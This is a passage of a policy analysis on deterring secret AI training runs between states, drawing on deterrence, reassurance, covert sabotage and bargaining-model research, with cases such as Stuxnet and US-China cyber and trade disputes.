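A government that overlooks small breaches may damage its reputation for resolve, the belief that it carries out its threats. Scholars disagree about how much this matters. Daryl Press studied European politics in the 1930s and Soviet-American relations during the Cold War. He found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policy-makers used an opponent's record of backing down to predict what that opponent would do next. In his view, leaders judge a threat by the opponent's power and what it has at stake.

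Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that this contrast is misleading, because leaders partly infer what an opponent cares about from its past behavior. In an article for War on the Rocks, they also argue that critics of reputation have studied a biased set of cases. A state with a strong reputation may face few challenges, so a study of crises will miss many of the cases in which reputation worked. In their own statistical analysis of which states get into disputes in the first place, they found that states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges.

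Press studied leaders who were already in a crisis, but a government considering a secret training run is not yet in one. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's findings are therefore more relevant to deterring such runs, although such statistics cannot show what leaders were thinking. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* reports that scholars increasingly agree that reputations exist and belong to leaders as well as states. It also raises the possibility that leaders earn them at home. If so, a government that dealt firmly with its own smugglers and developers might gain some credibility abroad.

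A reputation for resolve may not produce compliance. In a reply in War on the Rocks, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain points out that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Saddam Hussein considered America's conduct in earlier conflicts. He believed the United States would act against him and resisted anyway.

### The credibility of assurances

Saddam may have resisted because he expected the United States to overthrow him whatever he did. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that American threats often fail for this reason. Power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so, because a strong state can easily punish a target that has complied or come back with further demands.

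To include this fear in the violator's calculation, keep p, F and B as before and let q be the chance of punishment despite compliance. A violator that keeps its gain even if punished expects B − pF if it cheats and −qF if it complies, so the threat deters it only if (p − q)F is greater than B. With a penalty of 100, a p of 0.8 and a q of 0.1, the threat deters gains below 70. If the punisher becomes more powerful and p rises to 0.9 but q rises to 0.4, the threat deters only gains below 50.

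Cebul and colleagues tested their argument in a survey of a nationally representative sample of Americans, who read about an imaginary confrontation in which China made demands of the United States. The researchers varied how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint in the past. Greater power made China's threats more credible and its assurances less credible, while a history of restraint made its assurances more credible. Respondents were more willing to comply when they believed both the threats and the assurances. Ordinary citizens may not reason like governments, but the experiment has the advantage of measuring belief in threats and assurances separately.

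Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* reaches a similar conclusion from efforts to stop nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. Strong states successfully coerce others only about a third of the time, and Pauly attributes many of the failures to targets who expected punishment even if they obeyed. Libya shows how an assurance can work once and then lose its value. According to Cebul and colleagues, Muammar Gaddafi dismantled his nuclear programme after the United States repeatedly assured him that it would not seek to overthrow him. In 2011, the United States intervened militarily against his government.

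A coalition that controlled the supply of AI chips would have the same difficulty. It could threaten violators very effectively, but a country that gave up its own large clusters would depend on the coalition's goodwill afterwards. The coalition could make its assurances more believable by guaranteeing access to compute in advance and letting the country hand over its chips in stages.

Elaborate assurances aren't always necessary. In the model from *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, threats are useful in many disputes, but assurances are needed only where war would otherwise follow. By that reasoning, assurances matter most for the harshest responses to a training run, such as strikes on data centres.

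### Showing restraint from a position of strength

The state with the most advanced AI may also need to reassure its rivals to keep them from attacking it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could do this if it seemed likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting ability to get its way in every area of power. They doubt that AI will make such an advantage possible. But if rivals feared that the United States would use it to threaten their survival, they might go to war first, or try sabotage as MAIM suggests. A strategy of restraint would try to convince them that the United States would leave them alone even if it could destroy them.

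In Patell and Guest's model, the leading state wants to show that it won't fight, unlike the state in Fearon's game, which wants to show that it will. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It chooses a signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

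Suppose a preventive war gives each side a payoff of −20. Exploiting the advantage gives an aggressive leader 100, a restrained leader 0, and the rival −80. If neither happens, both sides get 0.

Neither sunk costs nor instalment costs can reassure the rival in this game. A restrained leader would accept a loss of up to 20 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would accept up to 120, because peace also gives it the chance to gain 100. An aggressive leader will therefore copy any signal that a restrained leader is willing to send. The honest government valued success more than the bluffer did in the earlier deterrence example, but here the bluffer values it more.

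Tied hands can work if the leader would lose at least 100 by breaking the promise. An aggressive leader would still make the promise to avoid war, but would then do best by keeping it. The rival never learns which kind of leader it faces and doesn't need to. Reducible costs work the same way if the leader puts up something worth at least 100 and gets it back only by showing restraint.

Tied hands also reveal the leader's type in one case. An aggressive leader might be so afraid of leaving its advantage unused that it would rather fight at once than bind itself, so only a restrained leader would make the promise. In the example, this requires the fear to be worth at least 20 and the penalty for breaking the promise to be at least 120.

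### Two obstacles to restraint

Patell and Guest call the first obstacle the power shift problem. A penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Audience costs could shrink too, since other states would have little power to punish a broken promise, and American voters might not object if breaking it benefited them.

The type shift problem is that intentions may change. Elections bring in new leaders, and sitting leaders may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. If the rival believes today's leader is restrained, it will hold back only while the chance of such a change is less than the loss from war divided by the loss from being exploited. In the example, this threshold is 20/80, or 25 per cent.

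Patell and Guest say that a shift in the leader's type can undo even the tied-hands solution. But by their own condition, a penalty of 100 deters an aggressive leader as well as a restrained one, so a shift would do no harm unless the new leader valued dominance at more than 100. Such shifts are most serious for signals that work by revealing intentions. A rival worried about them should prefer commitments that would bind even an aggressive successor.

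Uncertainty makes restraint easier. Suppose the rival sees a 90 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 90 per cent chance that the United States will get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then exploit it. The rival's expected loss is about 26 units, more than the 20 it would lose in a war. If measures of restraint cut the last probability to 20 per cent, the expected loss falls to 13 and the rival is better off waiting. If the rival had instead put the first two probabilities at 50 per cent each, its expected loss would have been 8 even without those measures. Restraint may also be needed only until the rival catches up.

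### Proposed measures

Patell and Guest think the United States could soon begin some modest measures, which would have to reinforce each other. Regular diplomacy would give rivals some evidence about American aims and let them notice if those aims changed. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint and require an audit whenever someone removed such a rule from a model.

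Congress could also make a surprise attack harder to order. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before using force, and closing loopholes that let presidents delay telling Congress about covert action. Any such law would need careful wording, because one earlier bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, which might exclude a rapid attack by AI-designed weapons. The Defense Department could tell more members of Congress about secret weapons programmes, though announcing new rules for AI-derived weapons might alarm rivals, who could infer that such weapons were close.

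A stronger approach, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would make it impossible to exploit the advantage. For example, American AI systems could be built to lack the dangerous capabilities or to refuse to use them against other countries. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a model that looks harmless could still help to invent a weapon or build a less restricted successor. Rivals would also need to be sure that the United States had no secret models, so it might have to let them track large amounts of American compute. The difficulty of finding hidden chips therefore limits assurances as well as threats.

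Patell and Guest's most speculative proposals include weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and an escrow in which a third party holds American assets and returns them only if the United States keeps its promise. In one version of the escrow, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This avoids setting a date for returning the assets, after which the United States would be free to attack. But the chips might be worth too little to restrain a country with a decisive advantage, or that country might take them back.

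Another proposal is a mechanism that would disable important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centres, if it detected an American first strike. Under a milder version in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to continue relief. A false alarm about a first strike would be much more dangerous than a mistaken complaint, and a rival might cause one deliberately. Reiter's history also gives little reason to expect any government to accept such a mechanism, since he finds that states have not let computers decide to start a war, even to make their threats more credible. Patell and Guest themselves think it very unlikely that the United States would give up so much sovereignty today.

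## Public or concealed punishment

A government that punishes another state for a secret training run can announce the punishment to the world, tell only the target, or let the damage look like an accident. Each option deters different people. The evidence for comparing them comes from Cold War archives, survey experiments, a formal model and two cases of hacking between states, so it applies to compute only by analogy.

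### Who learns what

A punishment can be public in several ways. It is visible if others can see its effects and recognise that someone caused them. It is acknowledged if the government behind it admits responsibility. The government may also publish evidence of the original violation or of its own response. A missile strike on a data centre would be visible even if nobody admitted to it. A government could also claim to have corrupted a rival's training run without offering proof.

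| Episode | Visible? | Acknowledged? | Evidence published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet pilots fighting Americans in the Korean War | To American intelligence, but not to the public | No | No |
| Stuxnet before June 2010 | Iran saw broken centrifuges, but apparently no attack | No | No |
| Stuxnet afterwards | Yes | Not officially | Yes, by private researchers |
| American charges against Chinese military hackers, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Detailed allegations, never tested at trial |

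The target of a punishment has no reason to change its behaviour unless it recognises the punishment and knows what it is for. Other would-be violators need the same information, because they respond only to the chance of punishment they perceive. Suppose a coalition punishes half of all violations with a penalty of 100 but conceals four out of five of these punishments. Outsiders who know how common violations are, but count only the punishments they can see, will estimate the chance of punishment at 10 per cent instead of 50. If violators keep their gains, the threat then deters violations worth less than 10 to the violator, rather than those worth less than 50.

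Publicity also creates a record of what happened to earlier violators, including those who cooperated once caught. Developers can judge the threat of punishment and the assurances about cooperation better from this record than from official statements. Allies who have seen the evidence are more likely to add their own sanctions.

When punishment is public, the punisher's own public may start to expect it every time. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) describes how American officials publicised cyber operations against Iran and Russia, and then told reporters about plans to target Russia's leaders if Moscow interfered in the 2020 election. Announcing these plans left the government less free not to retaliate.

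### When exposure weakens the rule

Publicly punishing a violation also reveals that it happened. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, describe two ways this can damage an agreement. Other states may conclude that cheating is common and would bring them little disgrace. They may also see the violation as a direct threat and break the rules to defend themselves.

In Carnegie and Carson's model, an enforcer discovers that one state has broken the rules and must decide whether to tell another state that doesn't know. The enforcer publishes if exposure would make the violator stop, which reassures the other state, or if the violator won't stop but the other state would comply anyway. It conceals the violation only if the violator won't stop and the news would lead the other state to cheat too. Carnegie and Carson found this pattern in declassified American documents on nuclear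 proliferation. In the E-International Relations interview *Austin Carson* (2019), Carson gives Israel as the classic example, since American leaders feared that exposing its nuclear programme would prompt others to seek the bomb.

When applied to compute, the model supports exposing violations early. Inspectors who find a hidden cluster before training starts can still have it dismantled, so publicity might stop the violation and reassure everyone else. Once a state has finished training a dangerous AI model and copied it, publicising the violation could end a pause in development, because rivals would hurry to catch up.

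However, an enforcer that conceals some violations makes its silence less reassuring. Suppose an enforcer would detect any cheating, and a state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is cheating. If the enforcer always published what it found, its silence would reduce the state's estimate to zero. If it hid half of all violations, its silence would reduce the estimate only to about 18 per cent. Carnegie and Carson suggest that an international organisation with less freedom to choose what it reveals might partly avoid this problem.

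### Letting a rival back down

Secrecy can also keep a confrontation between two states from escalating. Carson's *Secret Wars* studies how major powers intervene secretly in foreign wars and how their rivals react. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought American pilots for two years. American intelligence knew, and estimated in July 1952 that 25,000 to 30,000 Soviet military personnel were physically involved. Neither government publicly acknowledged the Soviet role.

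Carson calls this collusion and attributes it to both governments' fear of a larger war. If Washington had exposed the pilots, American hawks could have demanded retaliation against the Soviet Union. Staying silent left both governments free to limit the fighting and let each see that the other wanted to do so. A government whose training run has been sabotaged might likewise find it easier to abandon the project if its voters and generals never heard about the attack.

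The theory accounts for 12 of the 16 interventions in Carson's book, according to John Schuessler's review in Goddard (2020), *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*. Schuessler suspects that moderate stakes explain much of the restraint, because the powers could tolerate losing these wars. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to threaten its survival might show less restraint. Carson limits the theory to sustained interventions in wars that could spread, and told E-International Relations that secrecy in peacetime operations often has other causes. He also warned that collusion may encourage intervention by making it less risky. If victims routinely kept quiet about sabotage, rivals might attempt it more often.

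Denial can reduce pressure for retaliation even after the public has heard about an attack. Bloch and McManus (2024), in *Denying the Obvious*, asked 954 Americans to read a fictional report that ships resembling Iranian naval vessels had sunk two American oil tankers. Some read that Iran had admitted the attack, and others read that Iran had denied responsibility. Denial lowered support for escalation by nearly 14 points on a 100-point scale. An estimated 32 per cent of this effect came from doubt about who was responsible, 22 per cent from less concern for America's reputation, and 10 per cent from a weaker sense of insult.

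In a later experiment, readers also learned of eyewitnesses, satellite images and foreign intelligence pointing to Iran, and the effect of denial was less than a quarter as large. An earlier study by other researchers had found no significant effect. Denial therefore seems more useful after a cyberattack that leaves room for doubt than after a missile strike. Bloch and McManus also caution that the effect may be smaller when the attacker is stronger than Iran, since many people would oppose escalation anyway.

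### Threats that only governments hear

A secret act can still send a message if the target's intelligence services detect it. Carson and Yarhi-Milo, in *Covert Communication*, argue that leaders use covert action to convey their intentions, and cite Richard Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia. O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, summarises three reasons a target might believe such a message: the act uses up resources, risks provoking a counter-attack, and could cause the leader political trouble at home.

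O'Rourke objects that an open attack would usually involve more of all three, so a target could read secrecy as weakness. She counted 66 covert and 6 overt American attempts at regime change during the Cold War. In many of the covert cases, including Guatemala and Chile, American leaders thought an invasion would be more likely to succeed but did not care enough about the outcome to send troops.

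Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that the target interprets covert sabotage by considering what else the attacker could realistically have done. An open attack on a nuclear power's data centres would be so dangerous that the target might compare covert sabotage with doing nothing, and see it as a sign of resolve. A small country might see the same sabotage as a sign of reluctance to do more, because a powerful rival could have attacked it openly at much less risk.

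### Proof that gives away its source

A government that wants to publicise a punishment may be unable to do so without exposing its intelligence sources. If it proves a hidden training run by publishing an engineer's intercepted messages, the violator learns which channels are insecure, and other violators stop using them. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that fear of losing sources this way often deters states from revealing violations they would like to expose. They propose international organisations that can analyse secret intelligence and act on it without publishing it.

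International bodies have used secret intelligence before. According to Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance*, the United States passed intelligence in confidence to the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used more outside information, some of it secret, since the 1991 Gulf War. Carnegie and Carson found that strengthening the agency's ability to protect intelligence led members to share more of it and reduced the number of undeclared nuclear facilities.

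A compute inspectorate could treat intelligence as a lead rather than proof. A member state would give a small vetted team the location of a suspected site, the likely dates of the run, and only as much about the source as the team needed to judge its reliability. The team would compare the lead with chip records and power data, ask other members what they knew, and send inspectors. If the inspectors found the run, the inspectorate could publish their findings without the original intelligence. Governments that distrusted the accuser would then have evidence that did not depend on its word.

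Leaks or false leads could cause this arrangement to fail. After someone leaked a graph from the IAEA's investigation of Iran to the Associated Press, the Carnegie Endowment (2012) warned that careless vetting and handling of outside information could seriously compromise the agency's credibility. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, sees risks in sharing intelligence for both the intelligence services and the inspectors, but considers it critical to effective verification. The states that supply intelligence also gain influence, since they can choose to report their enemies but not their friends. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each want assurance that its leads about the other went only to the technical staff.

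### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. It changed their speed while showing operators normal readings, so the machines seemed to be failing by themselves. A security company in Belarus discovered the worm in June 2010. David Sanger reported in the New York Times in 2012 that the United States and Israel had created it, but neither government has officially confirmed this.

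The best-known estimate of the damage comes from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. In December 2010 it estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. It inferred this from machines that Iran had replaced around the beginning of that year. The figure is uncertain because Iran's centrifuges often broke without sabotage. Iran's president admitted only that malicious software had caused problems in a limited number of them.

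The length of the delay is even less certain. Sanger reported internal American estimates of 18 months to two years, but also that some experts inside and outside the government doubted them. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the RUSI Journal in 2013 that the evidence did not show a serious setback. Iran's enrichment capacity had grown while the worm was active, and its discovery may have helped Iran by revealing weaknesses in the plant. Both sides could be partly right, since a programme can grow and still be smaller than it would have been without sabotage.

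Iran continued its nuclear programme after Stuxnet was exposed. It cleaned its computers and had installed about 19,000 centrifuges by late 2013. American officials also blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks that began in 2012, and a leaked National Security Agency memo described them as retaliation for Western action against the nuclear programme. Iran denied responsibility, and the West had also imposed severe financial and oil sanctions in 2012, so it is hard to know how far Stuxnet motivated the attacks.

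Whatever success Stuxnet had came from interrupting Iran's enrichment, and concealment let it continue for longer. But while Iran's engineers blamed faulty machines, they had no reason to think that giving up enrichment would end the failures. The worm came with no demand and no promise to stop, so it could hardly have compelled Iran to do anything.

### The 2014 indictments and the 2015 agreement

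The United States took a much more public approach to China's theft of business secrets. In May 2014 it charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies and a trade union. China denied the accusation and withdrew from a joint working group on cyber issues. The officers never stood trial. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order allowing sanctions against people who profited from such theft, and by late August newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing to use it against Chinese companies.

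When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, both presidents promised that their governments would not conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal business secrets for commercial gain. The agreement did not forbid ordinary espionage. Because both sides made the same promise, Xi did not have to admit that China had done anything wrong. China made a similar commitment to Britain the following month, and the G20 leaders endorsed the principle in November.

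The security company FireEye tried to measure the effect in a 2016 report, *Red Line Drawn*. The company tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China and found that their successful intrusions fell from roughly 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by the spring of 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, soon after the indictments but more than a year before the agreement. Compliance was not immediate. Another company, CrowdStrike, reported attempted intrusions at American technology and drug companies in the weeks after the agreement.

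FireEye named several possible causes besides American pressure. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private profit. Private researchers had also exposed many of the groups' methods. The hackers may also have become more selective and harder to detect, in which case a company counting detected intrusions would record a fall even if the theft continued. The timing of the visit makes it likely that the threat of sanctions produced the promise, but there is much weaker evidence that the threat caused the whole decline.

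The improvement also did not last. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, and that December prosecutors charged two men with working with China's civilian intelligence service to steal data from companies around the world. China again denied involvement. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and the United States had imposed tariffs partly over technology theft. China could no longer expect to avoid economic punishment by keeping the agreement, although it may have resumed hacking for other reasons.

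The episode suggests that a public threat can extract a promise from a powerful state when the penalty is specific, there is a deadline, and the state can comply without humiliation. But this was a relatively easy case, because stolen business secrets were worth far less to China than superintelligence would be to a state that hoped to dominate its rivals.

### Sabotage that looks like a fault

Hendrycks and colleagues want MAIM to combine the advantages of secrecy and publicity. They point out that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even without bugs, which provides cover for many cyberattacks. Some of these attacks, they add, would leave few visible traces and cause little diplomatic damage. They also maintain that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack.

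Deterrence and concealment are compatible up to a point, because a government can announce a general policy of sabotage without admitting to any particular act. But a developer who cannot tell sabotage from ordinary failure may still find it worthwhile to try again. Suppose one in five large runs fails for ordinary reasons, and sabotage always makes a run fail. A developer who initially saw a 10 per cent chance of sabotage will put it at about 36 per cent after a failure. If another attempt costs 10 units, is worth 50 if it succeeds, and will fail if there is a saboteur, the developer can still expect to gain about 16 units by trying again.

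If a rival's public warning had raised the developer's initial suspicion of sabotage to 50 per cent, the same failure would raise it to 83 per cent. The developer would then lose about 3 units on average by trying again, so it would do better to stop. Sabotage therefore discourages this developer only if the developer suspects it. If the prize were worth 1,000 units, the developer would try again with or without the warning.

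The warning has the same effect when nobody has tampered with the run. A developer whose run has an ordinary fault will still be 83 per cent sure it was sabotaged, and its government may retaliate for an attack that never happened. Publicly declaring a readiness to sabotage while keeping each attack deniable therefore makes real sabotage easier to recognise, but it also makes accidents look like attacks.

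A saboteur could reduce this confusion by claiming the attack privately. It might give the target government a detail that only the attacker would know, state which activity has to stop, and promise no further attacks if it does. It could also deny causing other failures, though the target might not believe it. As in Korea, the two governments would know what had happened and could keep it from their publics. But the target would also learn that someone had penetrated its systems and would look for the weakness, so the saboteur might lose the access it needed to interrupt the next run.

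A private claim works best between two rival powers that already watch each other closely. It deters a third country only if someone tells that country too, and each additional government that knows makes a leak more likely. A coalition that wants to deter many possible violators therefore needs some penalties it can impose openly, such as sanctions or a ban on new chips, even if it keeps its sabotage secret.

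## When punishment provokes escalation

A state that is publicly punished may back down or retaliate. It could cut off minerals the punisher needs, hide its next training run more carefully, or go to war before the penalty weakens it further. Political scientists explain such choices with bargaining models. They developed these models for wars between states and usually illustrate them with invented numbers. The closest real case is the exchange of trade restrictions between the United States and China since 2025. That dispute concerns chips and minerals rather than secret training runs, so it is evidence of how the two governments respond to economic pressure, but not of how either would respond to an attack on a data centre.

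### Why rivals fight when a deal would be cheaper

War destroys wealth, so two rivals who foresee its likely result should both prefer to agree on something close to that result without fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical Strongland with an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville. If the prize is worth 100 and war would cost each side 10, Strongland expects 70 from fighting and Weakville expects 10. Any division that gives Strongland between 70 and 90 therefore leaves both better off than war.

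Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why rational leaders might fail to find such a division. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. They may also face a commitment problem, in which a bargain exists but one side could not be trusted to keep it.

Private information can make a risk of conflict worth taking. Suppose the United States can demand a concession worth 10 or one worth 6. A rival that depends on American chips would accept either. A rival with a good secret supply would accept only the smaller demand and would answer the larger one with a trade war that costs the United States 5. If American officials see a 60 per cent chance that the rival is dependent, the larger demand is worth only 4 on average, so they make the smaller one. At 80 per cent, the larger demand is worth 7 on average, so they make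 it and accept a 20 per cent chance of a trade war. A rival with a secret supply can't prevent this by announcing that it has one, because a dependent rival would make the same announcement.

Sole control of superintelligence looks like a prize that nobody could divide. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 2006 that indivisible prizes do not cause war by themselves, because the rivals could draw lots with the same odds as a war and skip the fighting. The obstacle is again commitment, since the loser of the draw could refuse to accept the result.

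These mechanisms make war possible but not certain. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Erik Gartzke argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis turned violent is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The models below are therefore better at identifying what raises the risk of war than at predicting one.

### When power shifts quickly

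Patell and Guest cite Powell's article as the standard demonstration that a shift in power can lead to war even between states that know everything about each other. In a simple version of his argument, two states divide a prize worth 1 in each period. Each values next period's gains at 90 per cent of the same gains today, so a steady income is worth ten times its amount per period. A war would settle the division for good. The declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning now, and war would reduce its payoff by 0.1 a period, so fighting gives it an average of 0.4 a period, which is worth 4 in total.

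If the weakening side keeps the peace, its rival can offer it at most the whole prize this period, worth 1. From the next period on, the rival will offer only enough to prevent a war, which is whatever war would then be worth to the weakening side. If that side's chance of winning falls to 0.1, a later war would be worth nothing to it after subtracting the losses from fighting. Peace is then worth at most 1, so it attacks now. If its chance falls only to 0.45, a later war would be worth 3.5, or 3.15 discounted to today. Peace can then be worth 4.15, so it has no reason to attack. The break-even point is a later chance of about 0.43.

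Both states do worse by going to war than by dividing equally forever. If war also reduces the rival's payoff by 0.1 a period, each state expects 4 from fighting, compared with 5 from the equal division. But the rival will soon be able to expect 0.8 a period from fighting, so the declining state has no reason to believe the rival will keep accepting 0.5.

In this model, the speed of the shift matters more than its size. If the declining state's chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in eight equal steps, the rival could compensate it at each step and there would be no war. An intelligence recursion would be dangerous for this reason if it turned a lead of a few months into military dominance before the two sides could renegotiate. A limit on compute might make war less likely just by slowing the shift.

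Punishment can also cause the shift in power that leads the target to attack. In July 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets, which in practice ended its oil supply. Japan had fuel for about two years at most, and its leaders, who had other motives too, decided to fight before it ran out. A ban on new AI chips works more slowly because the target keeps the chips it has, and it might tolerate each year's loss. It would be much more alarmed if it expected a rival to reach superintelligence while the ban lasted.

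### Attacking on suspicion

In Powell's model, power shifts regardless of what anyone does. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), instead made the shift depend on an investment, such as a weapons programme, that the rising state chooses to make. If its rival could always see the investment, the two would not fight, because the threat of war would deter any investment that shifted power enough to justify one, and the rival would tolerate the rest. War becomes possible when a state can invest in secret, because its rival may then attack a programme that it has only inferred, including one that doesn't exist. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

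The same numbers can be used to work out how much suspicion would justify an attack. Suppose the two states have been dividing the prize equally. If the rival has no secret project, peace is worth 5 to the worried state. If the rival has one, the worried state gets 0.5 this period and nothing afterwards. An attack is worth 4 either way, so the worried state does better to attack once it sees more than about a 22 per cent chance of a project. This threshold is much lower than the 75 per cent certainty the defender wanted before retaliating in the earlier example of attribution. The worried state attacks while it still thinks its rival is probably innocent, because waiting could leave it with nothing after this period.

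A more destructive war raises the confidence needed to justify an attack. If fighting causes losses of 0.3 a period, an attack is worth 2 and requires 67 per cent confidence. At 0.45 a period, even certainty would not justify one. The example also assumes that an attack would end the project, but the record of strikes on nuclear sites gives some reason to doubt this.

Inspection can prevent the war. Suppose the worried state sees a 30 per cent chance that its rival has a project, and inspectors would find 80 per cent of projects without ever raising a false alarm. Without inspection, the state attacks. If inspectors find nothing, its estimate drops to about 8 per cent and it leaves its rival alone. Inspection also gives the rival a reason not to start a project. It would otherwise be attacked whether or not it had one, but now it is safe without a project and runs an 80 per cent risk of attack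 with one.

A clean inspection won't reassure a government that is already nearly convinced. If its initial suspicion were 60 per cent, the same inspection would reduce it only to 23 per cent, which is still just high enough for it to attack. UN inspectors worked in Iraq in the months before the invasion and found no active weapons programme, but the American government remained sure that Iraq was hiding one.

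*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says a situation like MAIM would be stable only if governments could see much of each other's work and readily disrupt it. Both conditions probably hold while the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but that may change.

### Deterrence failures and spirals

When a threat seems to produce more defiance, the government that made it has to decide whether it threatened too little or too much. Robert Jervis described both possibilities in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In his deterrence model, the other side is an aggressor that advances because it doubts its opponent's resolve, and concessions encourage it. In his spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack. Threats then make both less secure, and reassurance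 would work better.

Whether retaliation dies out depends on how severely each side responds to the other. If each response is 80 per cent as severe as the act before it, the tenth response is about 11 per cent as severe as the original act. If each is 20 per cent more severe, the tenth is about six times as severe as the original.

Much of what governments can observe in a dispute over compute fits both models. A country that builds chip factories after an embargo may be preparing to race for superintelligence, or it may only want a chip supply that nobody can cut off. Some evidence is more informative, but none is conclusive.

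| Evidence | Suggests a deterrence failure | Suggests a spiral |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The project began before the threat | The project began soon after the threat |
| Response to a concession | Accepts it and carries on | Makes a concession of similar size |
| Response to inspection | Refuses even if its other secrets are safe | Accepts if its rival accepts the same |
| Scale of the project | Far more compute than its rivals use | Roughly as much as its rivals use |
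| Private documents and intercepts | Officials doubt the opponent's resolve | Officials fear attack or falling behind |

Responses to concessions are especially useful evidence because a government can prompt them itself by offering something small that it can take back. But a patient violator might return a small favour to gain time, so the government would have to increase its offers before it learned much.

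The distinction may disappear if leaders come to believe that the first state with superintelligence will dominate the rest. A frightened state would then race as hard as an ambitious one, because only the winner would feel safe. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such a race is self-defeating, because the assumptions that make it look attractive also make it likely to end in a great-power war.

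### How likely is preventive war?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent someone else from gaining one.

A state may be more willing to attack to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent a rival's. The bargaining model offers one possible reason, which is that the state with the monopoly would be fighting from strength. Suppose war reduces a state's payoff by 0.45 a period. A state that fears a rival's monopoly has a 0.5 chance of winning now and a 0.1 chance later. An attack is worth 0.5 to it and peace can be worth 1, so it keeps the peace. A state that already has the monopoly might have a 0.9 chance of winning now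 and a 0.5 chance once its rival catches up. An attack is worth 4.5 to it and peace at most 1.45, so it attacks. Real governments don't always follow this reasoning. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it.

Nuclear weapons are a strong argument for Burdette and Demelash's position. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon, like Delaney, doubts that advanced AI would let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. He adds that the attacker could not test such a complicated operation in advance, and that the defender could respond with decoys and other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, a country that loses the race can still deter an invasion, and the drop from 0.5 to 0.1 in the example is far too pessimistic.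 *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* makes the related argument that on the battlefield, where opponents adapt, even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easily.

Attacking would also be very difficult. Mazarr points out that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also shares MIRI's doubts about red lines and visibility.

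Others see much more danger. The LessWrong essay argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high if states rely on threats of sabotage, and also if the United States races to control AI by itself. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range of estimates and Burdette's work at the low end.

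Much of this disagreement is about what leaders will believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state might attack because it fears a disarming strike, even if such a strike is impossible. Sarah Kreps thinks a long, murky period before human-level AI arrives would lead to miscalculation, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. This is hard to reconcile with Powell's argument that rapid shifts cause wars, since a declining state still has a reason to attack during a fast change that everyone can see. Both can be right if the added safety comes mostly from openness rather than speed.

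For two nuclear powers, the low estimate seems better. Economic retaliation is a far more likely form of escalation, and it has already happened.

### Chips for minerals in 2025

By the spring of 2025, the United States and China had begun imposing restrictions of this kind on each other. In April, after the United States sharply raised tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic parts. In May, the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted those restrictions in July, after China agreed to speed up its mineral exports.

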